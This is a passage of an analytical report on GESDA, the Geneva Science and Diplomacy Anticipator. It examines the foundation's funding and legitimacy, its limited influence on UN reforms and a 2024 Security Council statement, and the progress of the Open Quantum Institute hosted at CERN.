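# GESDA, the United Nations and Geneva's role in governing new technology

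## What GESDA is, and the case for and against it

The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA) is a private, non-profit foundation that the Swiss federal government and the Canton of Geneva set up in 2019 with the support of the City of Geneva. It asks scientists what their fields may discover over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and brings the answers to diplomats, officials, companies and philanthropists before the resulting technologies are in wide use. GESDA calls this anticipatory science diplomacy. Its backers argue that diplomats who hear of a technology early can agree on how to use and govern it while agreement is still possible, and that this will make the United Nations and other multilateral bodies work better.

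### International Geneva and its host state

International Geneva is the usual name for the UN offices, international organisations, diplomatic missions and NGOs in and around the city. Gual Soler (2025), in *Anticipatory Science Diplomacy*, GESDA's framework paper, counts 43 international organisations, 184 diplomatic representations and 750 NGOs. The World Health Organization, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and CERN are all based there. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is an intergovernmental body outside the UN system.

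As the host state, Switzerland provides these organisations with premises, legal status and support. In GESDA's *Taking the Pulse of Diplomacy*, a set of essays from 2021, Swiss foreign minister Ignazio Cassis described the two roles this gives the country. Switzerland defends its own interests like any other state, and it also tries to offer all states good conditions for governing together.

In February 2019 the Federal Council, Switzerland's national government, asked parliament for CHF 111.8 million to fund the country's role as host state from 2020 to 2023, a little less than the CHF 117.2 million of the previous four years (*Federal Council strengthens Switzerland's position as host state*, 2019). It wanted Geneva to be the best place to discuss the issues that would dominate the coming decades, such as genetics and the effect of artificial intelligence on work. On the same day it approved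 the creation of GESDA. In a later release, the Council gave the foundation two aims: to work out how the world should respond to new technology, and to make sure that the world does so in Geneva.

### Founding, money and legal form

Accounts of GESDA's age differ because they count from different steps. According to GESDA's *Our Story*, the idea came from Geneva+, a working group that the foreign ministry launched in 2015 to find ways to strengthen the city's role in global governance. GESDA's *How it all started* dates the project to 2018, and some press reports give that year for the foundation itself. But the Federal Council only approved the foundation on 20 February 2019, and the federal and cantonal governments approved its statutes the same year. The board settled its priorities that December, and GESDA (2019) announced that operations would start on 1 January 2020.

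For a three-year start-up phase, the foreign ministry contributed CHF 3 million in total, and the canton and the city each approved CHF 300,000, subject to votes in their own parliaments. On 4 March 2022 the Swiss Federal Council extended the foundation's mandate by ten years, to 2032, and promised CHF 3 million a year from 2023, tripling the annual federal contribution (*Science diplomacy*, 2022). This covers just under a third of GESDA's budgeted basic costs, which are therefore a little over CHF 9 million a year.

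Much of the rest has to come from private sources. GESDA's *Founders and partners* describes the public money as seed funding that philanthropic donations "fully matched", but gives no amounts. A full match of the planned public contributions would be about CHF 3.6 million for the start-up phase. Private partners include Wellcome, the London research foundation, with which GESDA (2023) announced a collaboration, and the Swiss bank UBS, which supports the Open Quantum Institute, a programme that GESDA designed and CERN hosts.

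Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, the former head of Nestlé, has chaired the board since the beginning and still held the post when the GESDA Summit, the foundation's annual October meeting, opened in 2026. His first deputy, chosen by the Federal Council, was Patrick Aebischer, a former president of EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Later board members include Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, and Henrietta Fore, a former head of UNICEF. Marilyne Andersen, a professor at EPFL, runs the foundation as director general with a staff of about 30.

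GESDA also has four fora, for academics, diplomats, citizens and what it calls the "impact" community of business and philanthropy. The academic and diplomatic fora first met jointly in December 2020. GESDA (2020) listed 68 scientists and 17 senior policymakers. The scientists had written ten briefs on subjects from genome editing to decarbonisation.

GESDA's legal form limits what it can do. It is a foundation under Swiss private law, and the federal authority for foundations supervises it. It has no member states and is not based on a treaty, and the mandate that the Federal Council extended in 2022 is Swiss. It has no seat, vote or mandate in the UN, and it cannot table a resolution or commit an agency to anything. It can inform people, bring them together and start projects, but a government or an international organisation has to take up the work for it to go further.

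Alexandre Fasel, then Switzerland's special representative for science diplomacy, presented this as an advantage. He told an audience in Geneva that people in existing institutions immediately fall back on their negotiating habits, whereas a foundation can offer room to think without preconditions. "GESDA is nimble," he said, as The Geneva Observer reported in *The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA) is putting science* (2022).

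### From the Radar to a host institution

GESDA's work starts with the Science Breakthrough Radar, a regularly updated survey of what scientists expect in their fields at 5, 10 and 25 years. More than 500 scientists contributed to the first edition, in autumn 2021. By September 2026, GESDA's *The Anticipation Summit* reported 42 topics and more than 2,400 contributors from over 90 countries. The topics include artificial intelligence, quantum computing, synthetic biology, cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, and diplomacy. Digital Watch's *Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator*, an entry in a directory of digital policy organisations, counts more than 300 predictions in the Radar.

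The Radar collects expert judgements, and its headline figures measure how many experts GESDA consulted, not how often they were right. Their accuracy is becoming possible to check, since the five-year forecasts in the 2021 edition fell due in 2026. Joseph D'Cruz, then an adviser at the UN Development Programme, described a more modest purpose in GESDA's *Anticipatory Science Diplomacy in Practice*, a set of interviews with officials of international organisations. He said that nobody can foresee what will happen in 25 years, but that policymakers can learn to prepare for several possible developments.

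The next stage is discussion. The largest event is the GESDA Summit, which drew over 900 people in 2021 and nearly 1,000 in 2026, according to La Télé's *L'IA et les records de vitesse de la science* (2026). Smaller workshops, called Anticipatory Situation Rooms, bring together scientists, diplomats, companies and civil society groups to work on one technology. Participants look for gaps in what each side understands and learn about the others' motives, constraints and timescales. GESDA also uses role play. In its Quantum Diplomacy Game, players first imagine a future in which the technology has arrived without adequate rules. They then return to the present, play the roles of scientists, diplomats, industry, citizens and media, and propose measures that might have prevented the problems. A debriefing compares their choices with the original scenario.

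If a topic seems ready, a task force designs a project and tests it on a small scale. GESDA then looks for a host with the standing and staff to run it. The Open Quantum Institute went through these steps. The 2021 Radar singled out quantum computing, a task force had agreed on the institute by the end of 2022, and CERN became its host.

The sequence depends on timing. Gual Soler uses the term "anticipatory window" for the period after an advance becomes conceivable and before it is used, and argues that intervention has the best chance then. The experts expected quantum computing to have its first effects on society within five to ten years. The window has largely closed for artificial intelligence, as Andersen conceded in January 2026 on *Can a science and diplomacy partnership save the world?*, an episode of SWI swissinfo.ch's podcast *Inside Geneva*. She said that there is no longer a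 safe space to discuss rules for AI because companies are already racing each other, and that the horizons of 5, 10 and 25 years may themselves prove too long. GESDA can still look ahead to what AI will do to robotics or biology, and the subject ran through the 2026 summit, ahead of the world AI summit in Geneva in 2027.

### The case for early foresight

Cassis based his argument on anticipation, participation and impact. He wrote that states tend to act only once a crisis is upon them, and that it took the Second World War to produce the present international system. A more mature community of states would act earlier, guided by a good understanding of what lies ahead. But he drew on the experience of preventing mass atrocities to argue that early warning achieves little if nobody feels responsible for acting on it. He therefore wanted the people foresight is supposed to influence to participate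 in producing it. He gave impact the most weight because he thought the legitimacy of the enterprise lay in practical solutions. He admitted that linking a distant forecast to an immediate decision is hard, and said he had seen no better proposal.

Michael Møller, who headed the UN Office at Geneva from 2013 to 2019 and then joined GESDA's board, argued that states now share power with companies, cities, philanthropists, NGOs and armed groups, and that networks now operate alongside traditional diplomacy. He borrowed the word "polylateralism" from Pascal Lamy, the former head of the World Trade Organization, to describe cooperation that includes all these actors and draws its legitimacy from results rather than formal structure. On this view, GESDA's lack of a seat at the UN matters less than it seems, because much governing already happens outside the UN.

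Gual Soler's paper turns these ideas into a programme with four parts: anticipating science, acting as an honest broker, prototyping solutions and training leaders. It adds two claims that set GESDA apart from other foresight bodies. The first is that most of them dwell on the risks of new technology and neglect its opportunities. The second is that when states cannot reach a consensus, a coalition of the willing can build and test something small, which the multilateral system can adopt once it works.

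This plausibly offers diplomats a modest benefit, which some in Geneva saw early on. Paul Bekkers, the Dutch ambassador to the UN there, told The Geneva Observer in 2022 that many of his colleagues steer technical organisations without a scientific background and need to know what is coming.

### Legitimacy, interests and proof

Cassis, one of GESDA's founders, reminded his colleagues in the 2021 essay that they were "an intellectual elite with a weak democratic legitimacy" and urged them to ground their international work in democratic institutions at home. Nobody elected the scientists who contribute to the Radar or the guests at the summit, and GESDA's board does not answer to any assembly of states.

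The problem extends beyond who is invited to how GESDA works. In the same essay Cassis regretted that states increasingly rely on non-binding agreements, or soft law, which bypass parliaments. Prototyping by small coalitions has a similar effect. Gual Soler presents it as a way around the gridlock of seeking global consensus directly, so parliaments and absent governments are involved, if at all, only after others have done the design. GESDA can answer that a prototype binds nobody, so any state may ignore it. That answer is good for a voluntary programme that offers access to quantum computers, but weaker for a set of principles or rules, because whoever writes the first draft often decides what is debated later.

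A convener also needs people to believe that it has no stake in the outcome. Ulrike Till of WIPO told GESDA that the difficulty is holding such discussions without giving "the impression of an implied agenda". Part of GESDA's agenda is explicit, since its *Our mission* includes keeping Switzerland and Geneva "a prime location for multilateralism". A delegate from a rival host city, or from a country that would like more UN work done closer to home, may not share that aim.

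GESDA's preference for opportunities over risks is also a position. The Geneva Observer found the first summit "overly infused" with techno-optimism, though it attributed this partly to the excitement of the launch. Two of the officials GESDA interviewed had similar reservations. Till thought that changes in behaviour could already ease some of the problems people are waiting for a breakthrough to solve. Nadia Isler, who directed the SDG Lab at the UN Office at Geneva, warned against treating digital technology as a simple fix for development problems.

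GESDA's private funding and leadership drew the earliest political opposition. *Staatsgeld für eine Antizipator-Stiftung* (Gsteiger 2025), a chronicle from the University of Bern, records that two Social Democratic members of parliament, Fabian Molina and Samira Marti, asked the government in March 2019 why people with ties to Nestlé should lead the foundation. Brabeck-Letmathe had run the company, and Aebischer had sat on the board of its subsidiary Nestlé Health Science. The Federal Council replied that the two men's experience and reputation would give GESDA global reach. In June Molina moved to strike out the CHF 3 million and lost 137 to 51.

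Both critics objected to the arrangement itself. Neither showed that a company had steered GESDA's work, which had not yet begun. Their objection still applies, because GESDA must raise much of its budget from donors while it helps to choose which technologies diplomats discuss. For example, the bank UBS supports the Open Quantum Institute. Gual Soler notes that defence and finance companies had done almost all the earlier work on applications of quantum computing. UBS's involvement doesn't prove improper influence, but it gives outsiders a reason to ask who sets the priorities.

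The value of foresight is also hard to prove. If a government prepares for a technology and nothing goes wrong, nobody can be sure that the forecast made the difference. Several advisers can claim the credit if the government acted on what everyone in the field was already saying. Isler called anticipation "never a very easy sell" in politics and suggested collecting real cases to see how foresight could have changed the outcome. Jeremy Farrar, who directed the Wellcome Trust and sat on GESDA's board, offered Covid-19 as such a case in a 2021 essay. By his account, experts had predicted a pandemic for years, and Britain and the United States had detailed plans, but they failed anyway. Farrar blamed social and political short-sightedness and concluded that foresight must come with coalitions that are ready to act. The example is awkward for GESDA because it supports the part of its method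 that brings people together far more than it supports the Radar.

These difficulties make outside judgement valuable, but the most prominent assessment of the start-up phase came from the Federal Council, which co-founded and funds GESDA. In 2022 it called the phase successful, citing the 500 scientists behind the Radar and the 900 people at the summit. Those numbers show that GESDA can attract many participants. Two members of parliament objected to the leadership, and journalists have raised doubts about optimism and reach, but this named criticism does not amount to an opposing camp. Imogen Foulkes, who hosts *Inside Geneva*, asked Andersen directly whether GESDA could influence anything. Andersen answered that there is still time to prepare for quantum computing and for devices that connect brains to computers, and also that GESDA is small.

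Foulkes's question covers three more precise ones. Can a UN text or decision be traced to GESDA's work, and not merely to ideas that many others shared? Has GESDA produced anything lasting with Geneva's institutions, with a host that commits its own staff and money? And does Geneva gain as a host city because GESDA's presence leads organisations and negotiations to come or stay?

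## From Our Common Agenda to the Summit of the Future: did GESDA influence the UN?

When the UN turned 75 in 2020, its member states asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, how to improve international cooperation. He answered in September 2021 with the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021), a 60-page report written during the Covid-19 pandemic. Guterres warned that future crises could be worse and wanted the UN to prepare for them earlier. Several of his proposals fell within GESDA's field, and GESDA was about to publish its first Radar. If GESDA has influenced the UN, its influence is most likely to appear in the reforms that followed.

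### What Guterres proposed and what became of it

Four of the proposals concerned science and foresight. Guterres wanted a Futures Lab to help the UN plan for the long term, and a regular Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report. He also wanted to bring back the Scientific Advisory Board, which had advised his predecessor, Ban Ki-moon. Governments would then meet at a Summit of the Future to agree on what to do.

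His office set up the Futures Lab in 2023. In a funding document from the end of 2024, the lab described a small central team, with staff in New York, Geneva, Nairobi and Helsinki, that trains UN officials in foresight and helps them use it (UN Futures Lab, 2024). The lab had produced the UN's first foresight guide and helped the UN Environment Programme with a foresight report, and it ran a network of about 2,250 people. It requested $1.88 million for 2025, roughly a fifth of GESDA's basic yearly costs.

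GESDA therefore had money and scientific contacts that the Lab could have used. The Lab's document describes the roles of six UN partners, and GESDA is not among them. But it describes outside partners mainly by type, such as universities and companies, so the omission does not prove that the two never worked together.

Guterres announced the new Scientific Advisory Board in August 2023. He appointed seven outside scientists, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, to work alongside the chief scientists of UN agencies. The UN published its first Global Risk Report in 2025.

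The General Assembly decided in September 2022 to hold the Summit of the Future two years later. On 22 September 2024, governments adopted the Pact for the Future and its two annexes, the Global Digital Compact and the Declaration on Future Generations. The United Nations University's *What could the Pact for the Future mean for Geneva?* describes deep disagreements and some tense moments in the last 24 hours of negotiation.

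### GESDA's dealings with the Secretariat

The first Radar came out in October 2021, a month after Guterres's report, so it could not have shaped the report. GESDA did not get its founding idea from Guterres either, since the Swiss working group behind the foundation dates from 2015.

GESDA had been operating since January 2020, however, and could have sent Guterres its views while he was preparing the report. The United Nations' *Acknowledgments and selected references* lists nearly 40 written contributions, none from GESDA. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the CRISPR method of genome editing, and her institute sent one, as did Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in artificial intelligence. The United Nations Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, contributed a report on future thinking and future generations. The UN describes the list as incomplete and says that Guterres also drew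 on discussions and presentations, so GESDA may have contributed informally. But people working on genome editing and AI, two of GESDA's main subjects, could reach him without GESDA.

On 1 February 2022, GESDA, then a new foundation, held a briefing at the UN Office at Geneva to present itself to diplomats who might find it useful. Michael Møller, the office's former head, introduced the briefing, Alexandre Fasel spoke for Switzerland, and Daria Robinson, who directed GESDA's diplomacy forum, explained the foundation's work. The slides for GESDA's *Special Briefing* (2022) cover the Radar's 216 possible breakthroughs and eight ideas for projects, including the future Open Quantum Institute and work on "neuro rights", which would protect people from misuse of brain technology. They cite the UN's development goals and the right to share in scientific advancement in the Universal Declaration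 of Human Rights, but do not mention Our Common Agenda or propose a reform of the UN.

Guterres's envoy on technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, told the second GESDA Summit on 12 October 2022 that GESDA had "built a niche for itself" and called the Radar an "impressive tool" for policymakers (Gill, 2022, *Remarks by the Envoy on Technology at the 2nd Annual GESDA Summit*). He then invited everyone in the room to visit his office's website and consider contributing to the Global Digital Compact. The invitation was to a public consultation and gave GESDA no special role.

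Gill also gave a warning that applies to GESDA's own method. He asked who chooses the problems that technology is supposed to solve, and for whom. He had heard people "even in this town" speak of problem-owners and solution-owners, and thought these terms reflected an imbalance of power.

There is no known record of GESDA making a submission to the Compact or of its staff helping to prepare the Summit of the Future. Relations with the UN in Geneva stayed warm. GESDA reported that Tatiana Valovaya, director-general of the UN Office there, gave a welcome address at the 2024 GESDA Summit. In remarks that UN Geneva (2025) published, the head of the office said science diplomacy "offers a bridge between scientific foresight and policy action". However, guests who open a conference usually praise their hosts, and neither speech identifies a UN decision that GESDA changed.

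### The wording of the Pact

The Pact has a chapter on science, technology and digital cooperation, and also addresses the subject under peace and security. In Action 27, governments undertook to use the benefits of new technologies and address the dangers of their misuse, according to *Anticipating the Impact of Scientific Developments on International Peace and Security* (2024) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation in New York that follows the Council's work. They also asked the Secretary-General to keep reporting to them on scientific developments that affect security and disarmament. Elsewhere in the Pact, governments promised to strengthen the UN's skills in data analysis, behavioural science and strategic foresight. The Declaration on Future Generations calls for the use of "science, data, statistics and strategic foresight" in long-term planning.

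All of this fits what GESDA had been advocating, but the UN adopted the language of foresight rather than GESDA's own term, anticipation. At a training week described in GESDA's *Day 1* (2025), Martin Müller, who directs its work on anticipation, said that people who practise strategic foresight usually work with a handful of scenarios, whereas GESDA tries to avoid scenarios as far as possible. The UN's Futures Lab trains officials in foresight methods, including scenario planning. If GESDA had been the main source of these ideas, the UN would probably have adopted more of its vocabulary and method.

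Agreements between governments rarely credit outside groups, so the absence of GESDA's name from the Pact means little. A better test is whether an organisation proposed wording that anyone can compare with the final text. The International Science Council, a Paris-based body that represents national academies and scientific unions, submitted such wording for the Pact's draft, though this does not prove that negotiators used it. No comparable text from GESDA has come to light.

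The International Science Council was also more visible at the summit than GESDA. The United Nations' *Building Bridges through Science Diplomacy* describes a session on science diplomacy that the Council helped to run at UN headquarters on 20 September 2024. It was one of dozens of sessions in the United Nations' *Summit of the Future Action Days Side Events Programme* (2024). The Scientific Advisory Board held one on trust in science. The Futures Lab ran one on strategic foresight with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the European Commission's research centre organised another on future risks with partners including the World Economic Forum. GESDA is not listed as an organiser of any session, even those closest to its work. It is also absent from the United Nations programme of virtual events, which does include a unit of the UN Office at Geneva. GESDA may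 have taken part in meetings elsewhere in New York, which neither programme covers.

### The Security Council

GESDA had a more direct route to the Security Council because Switzerland, one of its founders, held an elected seat in 2023 and 2024, the country's first. Switzerland could propose subjects, invite speakers and, when it held the monthly presidency, draft statements for the other members to consider.

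On 17 May 2024, Switzerland used an Arria-formula meeting, an informal session at which Security Council members can hear outside experts, to discuss what science could do for peace and security. The Swiss foreign ministry says on A Plus for Peace, its website about the Council seat, that Switzerland organised the meeting and brought speakers from GESDA and the technical university ETH Zurich. Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on "Unlocking the Potential of Science for Peace and Security"* (2024) lists the commander of the UN peacekeeping force in South Sudan as the third expected speaker.

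Henrietta Fore, a member of GESDA's board, spoke for the foundation. Fore (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Science for Peace and Security*, took one example from each of the Radar's horizons:

- Within five years, military uses of AI could speed up war and raise the risk of unintended escalation, while AI could also help mediators find common ground.
- In ten to twenty years, quantum computers could break the most advanced encryption in use, and related sensors could help to find landmines.
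- Within 25 years, brain technology could make soldiers more precise and less affected by pain or lack of sleep. It could also open the way to "brain hacking".

Fore offered to develop AI tools that would analyze past peace agreements, detect early signs of conflict and suggest ways to settle disputes. Her remarks came with two background notes, on quantum computing and on brain technology, which also promoted GESDA's projects in those fields. The notes give diplomats a quick introduction, but the one on quantum computing is imprecise in places. It describes quantum computers as "orders of magnitude faster" than ordinary ones, although they are faster only for certain kinds of problem. The main candidates, chemistry and materials science, are not identified until the later section on applications.

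The next contact came on 26 August 2024, when Switzerland hosted Council members in Geneva for the 75th anniversary of the Geneva Conventions. Every member except Russia accepted the invitation, as The Swiss Times' *Only Russia turns down Swiss UN invitation* (2024) reported. GESDA describes the session at its offices as a meeting between the foundation and the Council. Security Council Report's *Dispatches from the Field* (2024) lists it as the last of three sessions that afternoon, after UN satellite and weather experts had spoken, followed by the UN Environment Programme and the Red Cross federation.

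Fasel, by then the top official at the Swiss foreign ministry, opened GESDA's session. Fore spoke again, with Michael Hengartner, who chairs GESDA's academic forum. One visitor was worried about quantum computers breaking encryption. The speakers replied that quantum technology could also make encryption more secure, but nobody knew which would happen first. When others asked about biological weapons, the speakers admitted that armed groups outside state control might eventually get the tools of synthetic biology, despite efforts to restrict them.

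Switzerland took over the Security Council presidency in October. It sent the other members a draft statement on 4 October, and a week later foreign minister Ignazio Cassis told the GESDA Summit that he hoped to return from New York with an agreed text, according to The Swiss Times' *Cassis wants UN Security Council commitment to science* (2024). Cassis chaired the Council meeting on 21 October. The invited speakers, none of whom represented GESDA, were the director of the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), a neurosurgeon and a neuroscientist from Lausanne who had helped paralysed patients to walk, and the president of a Geneva centre on security governance.

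Cassis told the Council to rely on "high-level experts and tools, such as GESDA", according to the record of the UN Security Council's *9753rd meeting* (2024). Robin Geiss of UNIDIR said that his institute and GESDA would soon host a conference on quantum technology together. The only other Council member to mention GESDA was Sierra Leone, whose delegate said that the August discussion had shown an urgent need for the Council to prepare for the risks and opportunities of the new technologies. That statement is the best outside confirmation that a GESDA session reached its audience.

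Speakers raised GESDA's topics more often than they mentioned GESDA by name. Cassis predicted that brain technology would improve soldiers' precision, endurance and tolerance of pain, closely following the list Fore had given in May. Ecuador spoke of brain hacking. Slovenia thought that satellite images, AI and quantum computing could together identify places at risk of conflict and help with logistics and mission planning. Members had heard about mapping such places from the UN Environment Programme in August, and about logistics and mission planning from GESDA about an hour later. These resemblances suggest that some delegations used what they had heard, but they don't prove it, because Switzerland had also circulated its own paper before the meeting and many experts make the same points.

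Not everyone accepted GESDA's timetable, either. Geiss told the Council that quantum technology would make traditional encryption obsolete within five to ten years, about half as long as Fore had estimated.

### The Council's statement and what it lost

The Security Council adopted its *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2024) the same day. A presidential statement needs the agreement of all 15 members and, unlike some resolutions, is not binding. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, in *Opportunities and risks of science for peace and security*, calls it the Council's first on the impact of scientific developments. In the statement, the Council expressed its continued commitment "to take into account scientific advances more systematically, where appropriate".

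The text does not mention GESDA. It repeats the call for strategic foresight from the Declaration on Future Generations, which governments had adopted a month earlier. Its closest match with GESDA's work is a paragraph on how the convergence of several sciences may accelerate breakthroughs to an unprecedented degree this decade. Fore had made a similar point in August, and the text also calls, as she did, for greater "science literacy". Swiss officials wrote the draft and some of them knew GESDA's work well, so they could plausibly have taken these points from the foundation. But UNIDIR also warned of converging technologies, and the idea was common well before 2024.

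The first Swiss draft went further than the adopted text. According to Security Council Report, it would have invited the Secretary-General to consider scientific advances in preventing conflicts and planning missions, and to brief the Council on the subject every year. That paragraph was removed after one member asked for its deletion. References to the responsible and ethical use of science were also removed. Members objected to the draft three times before it passed.

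The Council praised anticipation but did not commit to an annual briefing, and Security Council Report does not name the member that had the briefing removed. At the meeting, Russia argued that the Council should not get ahead of talks already under way in other UN forums on cyber security, autonomous weapons and biological weapons. Several speakers, including Geiss and the delegate of Mozambique, supported regular briefings, and Cassis recommended them again in his speech.

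### Creating demand or meeting it

GESDA may have helped persuade diplomats that they needed scientific foresight, or it may have offered its services to people who already wanted them. Its record at the UN fits both explanations.

GESDA and the UN Secretariat under Guterres most likely responded separately to the same concern about new science. Guterres had asked for a Futures Lab before GESDA had produced its Radar, and no text links GESDA to the decisions on the Lab, the Advisory Board or the Pact. The concern at the UN was also much older than GESDA or Guterres's tenure. Sierra Leone reminded the Council that the General Assembly had addressed the promise and dangers of new science in a 1988 resolution.

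The Council also had its own history of discussing science and technology. Security Council Report notes that the chief scientist of the World Meteorological Organization spoke there in 2019 and a leading climate scientist in 2021. China says it led the efforts to hold the first discussion on emerging technologies, also in 2021. The United States organised a briefing on technology and security in 2022, and Britain one on AI in 2023. Switzerland built on this interest by widening the subject to fields such as brain technology that were still years from military use. GESDA made a difference here by supplying speakers, a place to meet and examples that Swiss diplomats could turn into an agenda.

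Swiss diplomats chose the topic, invited the guests, wrote the statement and negotiated it with 14 other governments. They might have managed this without GESDA, since ETH Zurich and institutions in Geneva could also have provided experts, though probably with less attention to discoveries 10 or 25 years away. It is hard to separate GESDA's contribution from the diplomats' any further because the same people were involved in both. Cassis helped to found GESDA and chaired the Council meeting. Fasel promoted GESDA at the UN in 2022 and, two years later, opened its session for the Council as the senior official of the ministry that funds it.

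GESDA therefore did influence the Council, but its influence depended on Switzerland's seat. Switzerland's term ended in December 2024, and without the annual briefing, the Council had made no commitment to hear from GESDA or any other scientific forecaster again.

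## Working with CERN, the ITU and other Geneva bodies: what has lasted?

A project may outlast a seat on the Security Council if a permanent institution takes it over. GESDA's clearest success of this kind is the Open Quantum Institute (OQI), which CERN has hosted since March 2024. The end of the institute's three-year pilot in December 2026 will be an early test of whether GESDA's projects can continue after their start-up funding ends.

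### Why access to quantum computers matters

Ordinary computers store information in bits, which are either 0 or 1. Quantum computers use qubits, which can be in a combination of both until measured. Quantum algorithms manipulate these combinations so that wrong answers tend to cancel out and right ones become more likely. This helps with some problems, such as simulating molecules, but does little for most everyday tasks. Heat and stray signals easily disturb qubits, so current machines make many errors.

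Few countries and companies can build quantum computers. The owners decide who may use them and for what, and the first to have a powerful one might be able to read other countries' secrets. The organisers of the UN's 2025 International Year of Quantum worry that this concentration will widen the gap between the Global North and South. GESDA responded by offering access while the technology is still immature, so that countries without a quantum computer could work out what they want from it and take part in discussing its rules.

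### From GESDA to CERN

According to the Open Quantum Institute's *Our journey*, the institute's design phase began in December 2020, ten months before the first Radar came out. The Radar listed quantum computing as one of 218 possible breakthroughs, and GESDA (2023) presented the institute as the result of that publication, but the published forecast can't have started the project. Both more likely came out of the same early discussions between GESDA's scientists and diplomats.

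A task force of scientists, diplomats, business leaders and philanthropists worked on the idea until the GESDA Summit of October 2022, where GESDA publicly proposed the institute. CERN openlab's *CERN joins with leaders from research and industry* reported that CERN, the University of Geneva, the two federal institutes of technology, Microsoft and IBM backed the proposal. GESDA then spent a year on what it calls incubation, testing the institute's planned activities on a small scale while it looked for money and a host. More than 180 experts, 40 organisations and 20 countries took part, according to GESDA's *Open Quantum Institute operations kick off at CERN* (2024).

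According to Swissinfo's *Open Quantum Institute to start in Geneva in March*, the original plan was to set up the institute within three to five years, but GESDA's chairman, Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, sped it up. On 13 October 2023, at the third GESDA Summit, GESDA and Cassis announced that CERN would host the institute and UBS would support it. CERN launched the pilot on 5 March 2024.

Lazuka explains in *The Open Quantum Institute launches its pilot phase at CERN* that the new institute became part of CERN's own Quantum Technology Initiative, which started in 2020 and is managed by CERN's IT department. CERN would have worked on quantum computing without GESDA, but GESDA added the focus on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, the contacts with diplomats, and a donor.

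UBS (2023) said that it intended to give up to CHF 2 million a year, or at most CHF 6 million over the pilot. Finextra's *UBS funds Swiss Open Quantum Institute* reported that the bank's chief risk officer, Christian Bluhm, joined the advisory board. Bluhm said at the announcement that a network in the field could help UBS "move fast" once the technology began to affect business. But the projects that GESDA described in 2024 dealt with food, water, health and pollution, not banking.

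CERN runs the institute from day to day, but GESDA has kept a say in its direction. Together they chair an advisory committee, which oversees the institute's development and first met in May 2024. GESDA also leads the work with diplomats and raises funds.

### What the pilot has produced

The institute supports "use cases", proposals to apply quantum computing to a problem related to the UN's goals. GESDA's *Progress Report 2024* (2024) reports 12 teams in October 2024, and *Celebrating one year of OQI's pilot phase at CERN!* (Yiannouli, 2025) reports 18 use cases in development by March 2025. CERN had planned to support only three or four projects during the pilot. The figure of 18 is less impressive than it looks because it includes teams that never got beyond a proposal.

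Each team first has to define its problem and show why a quantum computer might solve it better than the best existing methods. If reviewers approve, the team tests a small version on a simulator, an ordinary computer that imitates a quantum one, and then on a real quantum computer. In May 2025 the institute put eight full proposals before two panels with 42 experts in total (Yiannouli, 2025, *From ideation to proof of concept*). One proposal advanced, four teams got more time and three projects ended.

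The reviewers were evidently strict, even though some worked for companies that develop quantum computers, such as Google and IBM. The one blemish is that an employee of the Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership (GARDP), a non-profit organisation that belongs to the successful team, sat on the panel that judged the projects' social impact. Yiannouli does not mention whether that person abstained.

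The team is using quantum reservoir computing to look for new antibiotics. It feeds data about molecules into a quantum system, whose natural behaviour turns the data into more complex patterns. A simpler program can then be trained on these patterns to predict how the molecules' properties will change. In September 2025 the project had not yet reached the simulator stage.

An older project aims to find the best places for sensors that detect leaks in city water systems. Mexico City, which has to pump water uphill over long distances, loses about 40% of that water to leaks. The team includes UN-Habitat, the UN's agency for cities. In October 2024, GESDA reported that the first simulator tests were under way with Pasqal, a French maker of quantum computers. According to the Open Quantum Institute's *OQI Global Engagement in 2025* (2025), someone from the institute travelled to Mexico City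 with UN-Habitat in April 2025.

Neither project is a working solution. A simulation runs entirely on an ordinary computer, so a successful test cannot by itself show that a quantum computer would do better. GESDA also labelled all six projects in its 2024 overview as at least partly "quantum-inspired", which usually means that a method borrows ideas from quantum computing but runs on ordinary machines. Yiannouli's September 2025 account contains no use case that had run on a quantum computer or that a UN agency had adopted, and no later example is known.

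In 2024 GESDA listed six bodies, including the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Food Programme, that had "either validated the use cases or are in the process". It did not explain what validation involved or which of the six had finished. The institute's next collection of use cases, *White Paper 2025* (Ablouh, Addo and colleagues, 2025), is better evidence of UN involvement. It presents seven new use cases by experts from ten countries. Five of its authors work for the World Meteorological Organization in Geneva, and others work for UN-Habitat and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. These agencies have let their staff spend time on the research, though that does not commit them to using the results.

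All this falls well short of the Open Quantum Institute's early vision of "a market of quantum use cases" for the development goals by 2026. The technology is part of the reason. GESDA acknowledged in its Radar in 2024 that few applications are uniquely suited to quantum computers and that nobody knows which type of hardware will win. But GESDA had encouraged high hopes when it announced the institute in 2023, writing that experts expected quantum simulations to help reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The institute's staff have since been more careful. At a session for the ITU in May 2025, one of them stressed the importance of "dehyping" quantum computers, according to the institute's *ITU explores science diplomacy with the Quantum Diplomacy Game* (2025).

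The institute relies on companies for access to machines. Nine firms took part during the incubation year, and by October 2024 four of them had signed new agreements with CERN. Others have joined since, including the quantum company Qilimanjaro, which offered cloud access to its computers in December 2025 (The Quantum Insider, *Qilimanjaro Joins CERN’s Open Quantum Institute to Expand Access*, 2025). The number of agreements is a poor measure of access. A better one would be the hours of computing that researchers in poorer countries have used, but GESDA's progress report does not give them.

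Training has reached more of the people the Open Quantum Institute was meant for. The institute gives universities a kit for organising hackathons, short contests in which students develop quantum solutions to development problems. Its 2025 programme included events in Ghana, Thailand, Egypt and Uruguay. The institute reported that the Uruguay event drew more than 70 students from 11 Latin American countries, and that over 45 students attended Pakistan's first quantum hackathon in February 2026. The numbers are small, but these students would otherwise have had few chances to learn the subject.

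The geographic range of researchers has also widened. In 2024 the use-case teams drew on experts from 18 countries, eight of them in Europe and only two, Morocco and South Africa, in Africa. The 2025 collection has large groups of authors from universities in Ghana, Morocco and Lebanon.

### Is this governance?

GESDA's *The Open Quantum Institute* calls the institute "a multilateral governance initiative". In 2023, Cassis called it the first concrete proposal for how international governance could prepare for this century's challenges.

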